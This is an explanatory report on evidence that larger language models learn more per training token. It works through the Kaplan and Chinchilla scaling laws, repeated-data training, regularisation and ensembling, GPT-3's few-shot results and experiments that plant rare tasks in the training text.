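# Evidence that larger language models learn more per training token

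## What learning more per token means, and how it was first measured

One language model is more sample-efficient than another if it needs less training text to reach the same level of performance. Researchers have repeatedly found that larger models are more sample-efficient than smaller ones, though the size of the difference depends heavily on the method of comparison.

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it by running it over a large body of text, comparing its prediction at each point with what comes next, and adjusting its internal numbers to make the right continuation a little more probable. These numbers are the model's parameters, and their count (N) is the model's size. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English web pages average about 1.4 tokens per word. One full pass over the training text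 is an epoch.

A language model is usually scored by its loss, its average error in predicting the next token of text not used in training. If the model gave probability p to the token that followed, the loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats. Lower is better, and small differences matter. At a loss of 2.37 nats, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in eleven, and at 2.12 nats, about one in eight. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data.

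"Larger models learn more per token" can mean that a larger model reaches the same loss as a smaller one with fewer tokens, or that it reaches a lower loss with the same number of tokens. Both are true if the larger model's loss stays below the smaller one's throughout training. Loss falls slowly as a model trains on more text, so a modest gap in loss can correspond to a very large gap in tokens. The data-efficiency factor measures the gap in tokens. It is the number of tokens one model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number another model needs.

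### Kaplan's experiment

Much of the field's thinking on the subject goes back to one set of experiments at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models since, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. These counts exclude the embedding parameters, which turn each token and its position into a list of numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them. The team trained the models on portions of WebText2, from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. WebText2 contains 20.3 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

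A standard run made 250,000 parameter updates on about half a million tokens each, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or roughly six passes through the full collection. Repetition can cause overfitting, where a model fits its training text so closely that its loss on unseen text rises. On the full collection, the team saw signs of this only in the largest models.

The learning curves showed that larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens. An appendix figure replots those curves to show how much training each size of model needs to reach a series of fixed losses. Sample efficiency improves "by a factor of almost 100" between the smallest model that can reach a given loss and a very large one.

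That number depends on the target loss, so it shouldn't be treated as a constant. Every model has a floor, a loss that it would approach with unlimited text but never get below, and progress near the floor is extremely slow. If the target is just above the small model's floor, the small model needs an enormous amount of text to reach it, while the large model reaches it early in training. The factor grows without limit as the target approaches that floor, and shrinks for easier targets. Kaplan and colleagues compared against the smallest model capable of reaching each loss, which is a model close to its floor, so we should expect a large factor.

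### The formula and a worked example

To describe the joint effect of size and data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

Here L is the loss, N is the number of non-embedding parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training set, with each token counted once however often the model trains on it. The fitted constants are αN = 0.076, αD = 0.103, Nc = 6.4 × 10^13 and Dc = 1.8 × 10^13. The team stopped each run once the loss on unseen text stopped falling. The formula therefore gives the lowest loss a model could reach with a training set of D tokens, which can differ from its loss after a single pass over them.

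For a model with 1 billion parameters and 22 billion training tokens, the first term inside the brackets is about 3,518 and the second is 818. Their sum is 4,336, and raising it to the power 0.103 gives a loss of 2.37 nats. If the model is ten times larger, the first term drops to 643, so the second can rise to 3,693 without changing the loss. That corresponds to 4.9 billion tokens, about 4.5 times fewer than the smaller model needs. For a model of unlimited size, the first term vanishes and the second can rise to the full 4,336. This corresponds to 4.15 billion tokens, about 5.3 times fewer than the original 22 billion, so increasing the size more than tenfold reduces the data needed only a little further.

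By the same arithmetic, the 10-billion-parameter model reaches a loss of 2.12 nats on the same 22 billion tokens, compared with 2.37 for the smaller model. The smaller model's loss would never fall below 2.32 nats, however much text it trained on, so the data-efficiency factor has no finite value at a target of 2.12.

Rearranging the formula shows what the factor depends on. If N1 is the smaller model, N2 the larger one and D the smaller model's data, then

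factor = 1 + (D/Dc) × [(Nc/N1)^0.738 − (Nc/N2)^0.738]

where 0.738 is αN/αD. For a fixed pair of models the bracket is a constant, and everything above 1 grows in proportion to D. The 10-billion-parameter model saves a factor of 1.35 when its smaller rival has 2.2 billion tokens, 4.5 at 22 billion and 36 at 220 billion. Nothing about either model has changed. The small one has simply had more text, and has come closer to its floor.

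The reduction in data is even larger when the starting model is much smaller. With 1 million parameters and the same 22 billion tokens, the size term is about 575,000 and the data term is 818, so nearly all of the loss above zero in this formula comes from lack of size. A model of unlimited size would need about 700 times less data, or 31 million tokens, to reach the same loss. A 1-billion-parameter model, well within the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues trained, would get almost all of that reduction.

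The factor of 700 is not very reliable. The fit was excellent except for the runs on about 20 million tokens, where one epoch was only 40 updates, and 31 million tokens is close to that. The team also listed the small-data regime among its caveats, because it had not experimented with regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting) and improvements there could change the results. The factor of 4.5 is uncertain because 10 billion parameters is almost seven times the size of the largest model in the experiments. Both factors come from a fitted curve, so the learning curves themselves are stronger evidence that larger models learn more per token.

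### What Chinchilla overturned

The practical advice that Kaplan and colleagues drew from their results did not last. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget of computation, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. They advised using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. For example, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

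In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revisited the question by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and the number of training tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

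They summarised their runs in what is now known as the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which remains above zero because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the further loss that a transformer of size N would suffer even with perfect training. B/D^β is the loss that comes from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps.

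Chinchilla outperformed the larger Gopher, but it was also trained on more than four times as much text, so comparing the two does not show which model size learns more from each token. The formula can separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of text. The table applies the formula, with its published constants, to both models and to two hypothetical models of Gopher's size trained on more text.

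| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.30 trillion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.40 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Gopher's size, Chinchilla's loss | 280 billion | 0.75 trillion | 0.052 | 0.195 | 1.94 |
| Gopher's size, Chinchilla's tokens | 280 billion | 1.40 trillion | 0.052 | 0.163 | 1.91 |

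The larger model matches Chinchilla with a little over half the tokens, and with the same tokens it does better. This holds for any pair of sizes. Raising N lowers the size term, so the model can reach the same loss with a higher data term, which means fewer tokens. The larger model cannot match Chinchilla with the same amount of computation, however. Each token takes four times as much, so training on 0.75 trillion tokens takes about 2.1 times the computation of Chinchilla's whole training run.

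Compute-optimal training and sample-efficient training are therefore different goals. A compute-optimal model has the split between size and tokens that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. If text were the only limit, the best choice under both formulas would be the largest model one could build. Kaplan and colleagues had already reported that a model 2.2 times larger than the compute-optimal size needs 45% fewer updates to reach the same loss, but 20% more computation.

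The exact savings depend on the law's constants, and the published ones have turned out to be unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart and found that the law as printed fitted them badly. The printed constants were rounded too much, and the fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit is E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. It implies a compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio used for Chinchilla, while the original fit implied about 70. With the new constants, the model of Gopher's size would need about 0.54 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla instead of 0.75 trillion, so the correction increases the estimated advantage of size.

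Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error in Kaplan's advice to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters and normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every model and took losses from partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were worse than a run planned for that length would have reached. If anything, this should have hidden part of the larger models' advantage, because larger models reach a given loss earlier in the schedule. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving out embedding parameters, which make up a large share of a small model. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's allocation result by copying its batch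 size and learning-rate schedule, then corrected the setup until the discrepancy went away. All of these explanations concern how the best model size grows with the budget, and none implies that a smaller model could match a larger one on fewer tokens.

Researchers are still revising the form of the law. The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for size and data, which implies that a given increase in size lowers the loss by the same amount whether text is scarce or plentiful. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two grids of training runs, one with 404 combinations of size and data and the other with 134, and found that extra parameters lower the loss more when there is more text. Its revised law raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power k, much as Kaplan's formula does, and the best fits put k between 0.31 and 0.45. The additive law makes its largest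 errors where size and data are most out of balance, so comparisons between a very large model and a very small one are the least certain. In the new law, loss still falls with size at any fixed amount of data. The form of the equation guarantees this, but the equation also fits well, with an average error below half a percent on held-out runs inside each grid.

### Why developers train small models on so much text

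Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises the computation needed to train a model to a given loss, but it leaves out the computation needed to use the model. Training happens once, while running a model with N parameters takes about 2 × N operations for every token it processes, for as long as people use it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds the two together. In one of its examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text until it reaches the same loss takes 17% less computation in total.

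The strategy works only if small models keep improving when trained far past the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, and they do. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, one of them on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and saw no plateau, though the gains came more slowly than a scaling law fitted to ordinary ratios would predict.

Developers now train many language models on far more tokens per parameter than they did in 2022. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter according to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026). Bilibili trained Index-1.9B, which has 1.9 billion parameters, on 2.8 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,500 per parameter (*Index SLM Technical Report*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that the ratio of training tokens to parameters among models with downloadable weights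 had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent ones used about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla optimum.

By the published Chinchilla constants, a 70-billion-parameter model would need only about 1.1 trillion tokens to match an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 15 trillion, and by the corrected constants it would need about 0.36 trillion. Either way, the small model uses more than ten times as much text to reach the same loss. These figures are rough, because the small model's ratio of tokens to parameters lies far outside the range of the original fits and Llama's training text was different. In this comparison, the small model also takes more computation to train, but only about a ninth as much to run.

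The incentive to train smaller models on more tokens is stronger with a newer way of using models, in which developers have a model attempt a problem many times and keep a successful answer. This is often done, and a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes the compute for those attempts in the scaling law and finds that the best choice is then an even smaller model, trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

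## Training repeatedly on a fixed amount of text

Training a small model on far more text than usual works only while more text is available. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation that developers spend on training language models grows about fourfold. A developer who runs out of new text but not of computation can repeat the same text, build a larger model, or do both. This situation is also a cleaner test of whether size helps a model learn from each token, because every model gets the same unique tokens (distinct text, counted once however often it is repeated) and can train on them for as long as that helps.

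### How much a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. Repeating the data a few times barely raised the loss. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion unique tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion.

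To describe this, they kept the Chinchilla law but replaced the number of tokens with a smaller number, the effective data:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. In the four-epoch case, R is 3 and the expression in brackets is 0.181. Multiplying by 15 gives 2.72, so the three repeat passes are worth 2.72 passes over new text. The effective data is then 44 billion × 3.72, or about 164 billion tokens, compared with the 176 billion the model processed. Each later pass adds less than the one before, and the effective data can never exceed 16 times the unique tokens, or 704 billion in this case.

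Muennighoff and colleagues trained 93 models on 100 million unique tokens. For a single pass over that much text, the compute-optimal model has only about 7 million parameters. They got the best loss with around 20 to 60 times as many parameters and 20 to 60 epochs. This loss was less than half that of the single-pass model, but reaching it took thousands of times as much computation. A much larger model therefore learned more from the same text, provided it could go over the text many times.

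Beyond that point, adding parameters or epochs made the loss rise again. The team expected suitable regularisation to prevent this and did not include the rise in its formula.

### The dispute over excess parameters

Muennighoff and colleagues also discounted parameters beyond a base size, which was the compute-optimal size for one pass over the unique tokens. They used the same formula as for repeated tokens, but with a fitted constant of 5.31 instead of 15. By this formula, a model ten times the base size has an effective size of only 5.3 times the base, and no model's effective size can exceed 6.3 times the base.

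Because 5.31 is well below 15, extra parameters lose their value sooner than extra epochs do. The team therefore advised developers with limited text to use any additional computation mostly for more epochs and less for larger models. They tested this advice with 25 billion unique tokens and a limit of 9.3 × 10^21 operations. A model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law suggests, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss than a model of the suggested size.

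Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, traced the discount on size to a problem in the fit. Muennighoff's team had taken the constants of the underlying Chinchilla law from a fit to Hoffmann's runs, which used a different tokeniser, preprocessing and code, instead of fitting them to its own runs. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation in loss among Muennighoff's single-epoch runs, in which no text is repeated, while constants fitted to those runs explain 98.9%.

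With the corrected base law, the constant for excess parameters rises from 5.31 to 3,294. A model ten times the base size then counts as 9.99 times the base size, so the excess parameters are barely discounted. The original discount had mostly compensated for the error in the base law. The correction also reverses the advice, which now favors larger models and fewer epochs.

This reanalysis does not refute the 25-billion-token comparison, in which two models were actually trained and the smaller one did better. Lovelace and colleagues tested their own advice at 250 million and 500 million unique tokens, so the disagreement at the larger scale is unresolved.

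Their clearest test used 500 million unique tokens and about 2 × 10^19 operations. They worked out the best combination of model size and epochs under each of three laws, then trained a model with each combination. They report the results as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

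| Law behind the choice | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeated tokens as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The largest model reached the lowest loss after processing 1.5 billion tokens. Its loss was 0.14 nats lower than that of the smallest model, which processed 5 billion.

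However, much of that difference comes from overtraining the small model. In a separate run with half the computation, a 700-million-parameter model made only five passes over 500 million unique tokens and reached a perplexity of 18.48, much better than the 20.44 reached with ten passes. The 2.2-billion-parameter model's loss is only 0.04 nats lower than that of the five-pass run.

### Overfitting and weight decay

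Larger models have a disadvantage here that single-pass training hides: they overfit repeated text faster. Lovelace and colleagues measured this by training models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs and comparing each loss with what the Chinchilla law predicts if every repeated token were new. They fitted the shortfall with

penalty = P × R^1.68 × (N / U^0.64)^1.35

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant. For the same text and the same number of epochs, a model ten times larger has about 22 times the penalty. Doubling the number of repeat passes multiplies it by about 3.2.

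The formula shows why the 2.2-billion-parameter model did better than the 700-million-parameter one. The table breaks down each model's predicted loss in nats, calculated from the fitted constants.

| | 700 million, 10 epochs | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of an ideal predictor | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Size term | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Data term, counting repeats as new | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Overfitting penalty | 0.38 | 0.14 |
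| Predicted loss | 3.05 | 2.92 |
| Measured loss | 3.02 | 2.88 |

The large model does worse on the data term because it processed fewer tokens. Its size and a much smaller penalty make up for this, but the penalty is smaller only because its training stopped after three epochs. At ten epochs, the same formula gives a penalty of about 1.8 nats, far more than the model's size could offset.

The usual remedy is weight decay, a training penalty that pulls every parameter towards zero. A parameter then stays large only if training on the text keeps pushing it away from zero, which makes it harder for a model to memorise details that appear in only a few passages. Most developers set the strength of the penalty at 0.1. Raising it to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007, in a simpler, one-constant version of the formula.

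In single-epoch training, strong weight decay made the loss worse at every budget Lovelace and colleagues tried, but with repeated text and enough computation it improved the loss. On 500 million unique tokens with 3 × 10^19 operations, the best plan under ordinary weight decay was a 5-billion-parameter model trained for two epochs, which reached a perplexity of 18.16. That is worse than the 2.2-billion-parameter model reached with less computation. Under strong weight decay, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs reached 16.63.

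Kim and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 200 million unique tokens, with no limit on computation, and retuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs for each size. With weight decay at the standard 0.1, their 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even after they tuned the larger model's learning rate and number of epochs. When they tuned weight decay as well, the loss fell steadily as model size increased. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the 150-million-parameter model and 3.2, about 30 times the standard value, for the two largest models.

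They summarised the retuned runs as

L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. The estimated loss for a model of unlimited size is therefore 3.43 nats. The approach to that limit is quick. At 1.4 billion parameters the first term is already down to about 0.04, so all the further growth in the world would gain only that much. The limit is an extrapolation from four model sizes, although repeating the fit with different random seeds moved the estimated limits by no more than 0.02.

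Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached the same main conclusions in a later study of regularisation, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, retuning with strong weight decay lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. Increasing the size to 1.4 billion parameters lowered it only to 3.35, and their fitted formula predicts a loss of about 3.31 for a model of unlimited size. In that experiment, regularisation lowered the loss about six times as much as a fivefold increase in size did. These losses can't be compared directly with Kim's because the setups differ.

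Xu and colleagues also found that the gap in loss between training on 100 million and 400 million unique tokens widens as models grow, which fits the interaction between size and data that Videau and colleagues reported. Larger models make better use of scarce text but also gain more from additional text. Xu's team then added another regulariser, which trains the model on both the original text and copies with random tokens hidden. This had about the same effect as using 1.3 times as much unique text, and it helped the largest models most.

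*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) reaches a conclusion less favourable to larger models. Its formula has a term for overfitting that grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of unique examples. The formula therefore implies a best model size for any fixed amount of text. Beyond that size, loss rises even with unlimited computation and even if the developer keeps the best version from partway through training. The formula predicted unseen results better than five rivals in 16 of 18 tests, including both tests on Muennighoff's runs.

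That is good evidence for a best size under a fixed training recipe. It is weaker evidence against the steady improvement Kim's team found, because Bryant and Liu say their constants depend on the recipe, including its regularisation. Muennighoff's team kept weight decay at 0.1 for every model, whereas Kim's team raised it as models grew. With retuned weight decay, there may still be a best size above 1.4 billion parameters, but neither Kim's runs nor Xu's reached it.

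### Separating size from the other gains

The largest savings in text come from combining several methods, so model size accounts for only part of them. Kim and colleagues also tried ensembling, in which several models train separately on the same text, each from a different random start and with the text in a different order. The ensemble predicts a token by averaging the models' outputs. The models make different errors, and averaging cancels some of them. Kim and colleagues also point to a theory that a single model tends to learn only one of several useful features in the data, while separately trained models learn different ones.

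Ensembling did better than making one model larger. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a lower loss than the 3.43 estimated for a single model of unlimited size. Ensemble members worked best with twice the epochs and half the weight decay that were best for a single model. Overfitting that harms a single model can therefore help an ensemble.

Kim and colleagues converted losses into data-efficiency factors by estimating how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. In the table, "about" marks values calculated for this report from their fitted curves.

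| Method, with 200 million unique tokens | Loss | Data-efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe at its best size | 3.75 | 1 |
| Retuned, 300 million parameters | 3.57 | about 1.6 |
| Retuned, 1.4 billion parameters | about 3.47 | 2.09 |
| Retuned, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models | about 3.26 | 3.75 |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

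Regularising a 300-million-parameter model contributes a factor of about 1.6 over the standard recipe. Growing that model without limit contributes another factor of about 1.5, and ensembling contributes 2.3. Multiplied together, these make up the total of 5.17.

The split between size and retuning depends on the starting point, as it did in single-pass training. On the fitted curve, a retuned model with 150 million parameters has a loss of about 3.78, no better than the best loss from the standard recipe. If that model is the starting point, nearly all of the factor of 2.29 would come from size. The contributions also depend on each other, since without the stronger weight decay, increasing the model from 600 million to 1.4 billion parameters raised the loss.

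These experiments used very little text by current standards. Kim and colleagues repeated them with up to 1.6 billion unique tokens and found similar factors, about 2 for the retuned single model and over 5 for the unlimited ensemble. Their fitted curves imply that the savings would persist with more text, but this extrapolates far beyond the amounts they tested.

A larger factor comes from NanoGPT Slowrun, a challenge to reach the lowest possible loss with 100 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, matched a standard baseline trained on 1 billion tokens, a data-efficiency factor of 10. The models also ran ten of their 30 layers repeatedly during the second half of training, which adds computation but no parameters.

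No model in the ensemble had more than 1.8 billion parameters, and much of the gain came from combining models, so this result does not show the benefit of a single 18-billion-parameter model. The factor is also not comparable with Kim's 5.17, because the baselines differ.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, reports a rise in the factor with model size held constant. The team began with eight separately trained 1.8-billion-parameter models, each given 32 epochs, which together reached a factor of about 10. They then replaced these with many snapshots saved during a few long training runs. Between snapshots, they raised the learning rate to push the model towards a different solution, then lowered it to let the model settle. They also trained each new snapshot partly to match the previous one's predictions, and gave more weight to the snapshots that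 contributed most on held-out text. With 960 epochs in total, the factor rose to about 12.9.

Model size probably matters in Slowrun too. Mandal and colleagues say that a heavily regularised model that is very large for its data performs best in this setting, and theirs had 18 parameters for every unique token. But the factors of 10 and 12.9 come from models of a single size, so we can't use them to work out how much of the saving a smaller model would lose.

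An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that a small model can do poorly on limited text even when it has enough parameters to do considerably better. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate new text, then trained a fresh 300-million-parameter model on that text mixed with the original 200 million tokens, a technique called distillation. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of its size trained directly on the original text and an estimated 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. Even when the teacher was a single 300-million-parameter model, a student of the same size roughly matched the 3.43.

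## Few-shot learning and rare tasks: what larger models take from the same text

Average loss doesn't show whether a larger model is slightly better at everything or can do a few things that a smaller one can't. To find out, researchers have tested models of different sizes on particular tasks, and have also added tasks of their own to the training text.

### Eight models trained on 300 billion tokens each

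In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Training the largest, GPT-3, on the same number of tokens took about 1,400 times as much computation as training the smallest.

The team then measured in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt also includes solved examples, usually 10 to 100. The table lists zero-shot and then few-shot scores, in percent, for three of the eight models.

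| Test | Examples | 125 million | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, average of eight language tasks | 32 per task | 40.6 → 50.2 | 54.4 → 66.9 | 58.2 → 73.2 |
| SAT analogies | 20 | 35.6 → 30.5 | 52.7 → 53.5 | 53.7 → 65.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 50 | 0.7 → 2.0 | 15.4 → 55.5 | 76.9 → 100.0 |
| Restoring words with rotated letters | 100 | 0.6 → 4.6 | 2.6 → 27.7 | 3.7 → 37.9 |
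| COPA, choosing a likely cause or effect | 32 | 66.0 → 67.0 | 84.0 → 86.0 | 91.0 → 92.0 |

On SuperGLUE, few-shot examples added 9.6 points to the smallest model's score and 15 to the largest's. On the analogies, the examples lowered the smallest model's score and raised GPT-3's by 11.5 points. COPA was an exception because, although the larger models scored much higher, examples added only one or two points for each of the three models in the table.

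Gains in percentage points are also hard to compare when scores are close to 0 or 100. Examples helped the 13-billion-parameter model more than GPT-3 on two-digit addition, but only because GPT-3 was already right 77% of the time without them and could not go above 100%. GPT-3 with no examples still beat the smaller model with 50 examples.

Some of the benefit of examples comes from showing the model what form the answer should take. On one SuperGLUE task, the smallest model scored 0% without examples, far worse than guessing, and 42.9% with them. In LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model can't tell from the passage alone that the answer must be a single final word. Fill-in-the-blank examples make this clear, and they raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4% but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20 points.

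The word puzzles are better evidence that a model can learn something new from a prompt, because such puzzles rarely appear in ordinary text. In one, the model had to remove random punctuation and spaces inserted between the letters of a word. GPT-3 solved 8% with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. With 100 examples, the 13-billion-parameter model solved 27% and the smallest model 0.1%.

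Brown and colleagues could not determine how much of few-shot performance comes from learning from the prompt and how much from recognising a task already learned in training. They thought the answer varies by task, since a model must have learned to translate during training but may well learn to unscramble words from the prompt.

### What learning from a prompt measures

Kaplan and colleagues had already found a related result with ordinary text. Loss fell over the course of 1,024-token passages as the models had more earlier text to work from. It fell faster over the early tokens in larger models, which suggests that they need less context to pick up a pattern. On the first token, where there is no context, loss did not improve steadily with model size.

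The length of the training passages also affects these early losses. Modestly sized models trained on eight-token passages predicted the earliest tokens better than the largest model trained on 1,024-token passages, because the short-passage models could use all their capacity for those positions.

Neither finding measures learning per training token. In-context learning happens after training, so it measures how well a trained model picks up a new task. A model can do this well even if it used its training text very inefficiently, and Brown and colleagues list poor sample efficiency in training among GPT-3's limitations. Their comparison does show that larger models trained on the same 300 billion tokens were better at using a prompt. This difference in what the models gained from the text is separate from how quickly their loss fell.

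Language models have become much more capable since GPT-3, but outsiders can't tell how much of this progress comes from size. Leading developers no longer publish their models' sizes, and they have also changed their training methods and data.

### Planting rare tasks in the training text

A more direct test is to control how often a task appears in training. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of OLMo, an open language model, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. They used the same text in the same order for every model, and inserted examples of two invented tasks that are very unlikely to appear in ordinary text.

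Both tasks used 100 random tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. Each example was two of these tokens followed by an answer. In the comparison task, the answer was one of two arbitrary words, depending on whether the first value was smaller than the second. One example read "address analyze pony", where "pony" meant true. In the addition task, the answer was the token whose value equalled the sum of the two values, with 100 subtracted if the sum reached 100.

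Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The team trained models on half of them and tested on the other half, so a model had to work out the hidden values, or something equivalent, to pass the test rather than memorise examples.

The frequency ranged from roughly 1,000 examples per batch (the text used for one parameter update) to one example every ten batches. In the comparison runs, a batch held about 4.2 million tokens, so the rarest version appeared once every 42 million tokens, or about 5,000 times in a full run.

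Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and the difference appeared on both the training examples and the test pairs. Addition was harder. Only the larger models generalised to new pairs, and only when examples were frequent.

A lack of text does not obviously explain the smallest model's failure. It has about 7 million parameters, so in a full run it trained on some 30,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 45 for the largest model.

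### How common text erases rare lessons

Huang and colleagues attribute the result to what happens between rare examples. When a rare example appears, the update on that batch moves some parameters towards solving the rare task. Many batches of common text then follow before the next rare example.

A small model still makes sizeable errors on common text, and correcting them changes the same parameters that it uses to learn a rare task. These updates undo most of what the model learned from one rare example before it sees the next. A large model has enough parameters to fit common text closely, so its remaining errors there are small and the updates that correct them are weak. It therefore retains what it learned from the first rare example, adds to it with the second, and eventually learns the task.

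The simplest version of the theory has a single unit, which can align with either a common task or a rare one. Suppose that a rare example turns it slightly towards the rare task. After G updates on the common task, the fraction of that change still left is about

e^(−2ηG)

where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gap of 100 updates, about 14% is left. If there are two units, one can settle on each task, and the rare lesson is no longer overwritten.

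For larger networks, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified model trained on a mixture of regression tasks. Each task consists of features, the separate patterns that a model must represent to solve it. A feature's utility is

utility = π × λ

where π is how often the task appears and λ is how much the feature contributes to solving it. A network with room for N features ends up with the N of highest utility. A rare task loses out because its π is small, and a complex one because its solution is spread over many features, each with a small λ.

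The team checked this prediction on 32 tasks with one equally useful feature each. A network with room for ten features should learn the ten most common tasks and none of the others. The trained networks followed this rule closely. In a related experiment with several features per task, training for up to ten times longer did not lower the loss further. The small networks could represent the rare tasks, but the common ones took up their capacity.

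Two experiments on the OLMo models support the same explanation. In the first, the team kept the total number of comparison examples fixed but changed their spacing, from one example in every batch to 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Models did worse on the task when the gaps were long. Forgetting between examples would predict this result, but frequency alone would not, since the total was the same.

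The second experiment measured interference directly, again with 100 examples every 100 batches. The team found the direction of change that would best improve the comparison task, among only the neurons most involved in it. They then measured how closely the updates from ordinary text matched that direction, using cosine similarity, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction.

| Model | Overlap between ordinary text and the task direction |
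|---|---|
| 20 million parameters | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary text had almost no average effect along the direction the task needed. In the 20-million-parameter model, the effect was considerable and positive on average, but varied widely from batch to batch. This shows that ordinary text and the task were changing the same neurons in overlapping ways, but a positive average does not by itself show that ordinary text undid learning on the task. The evidence of forgetting comes from the task's loss, where the larger models kept more of their improvement between injections.

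### Learning faster and learning more

Huang and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a larger model may do better. The smaller model may be undertrained and will catch up with more text. Or the larger model may have learned something that the smaller one would never learn from the same mixture of text. Only the first is a difference in sample efficiency in the usual sense, because in the second case no number of tokens is enough.

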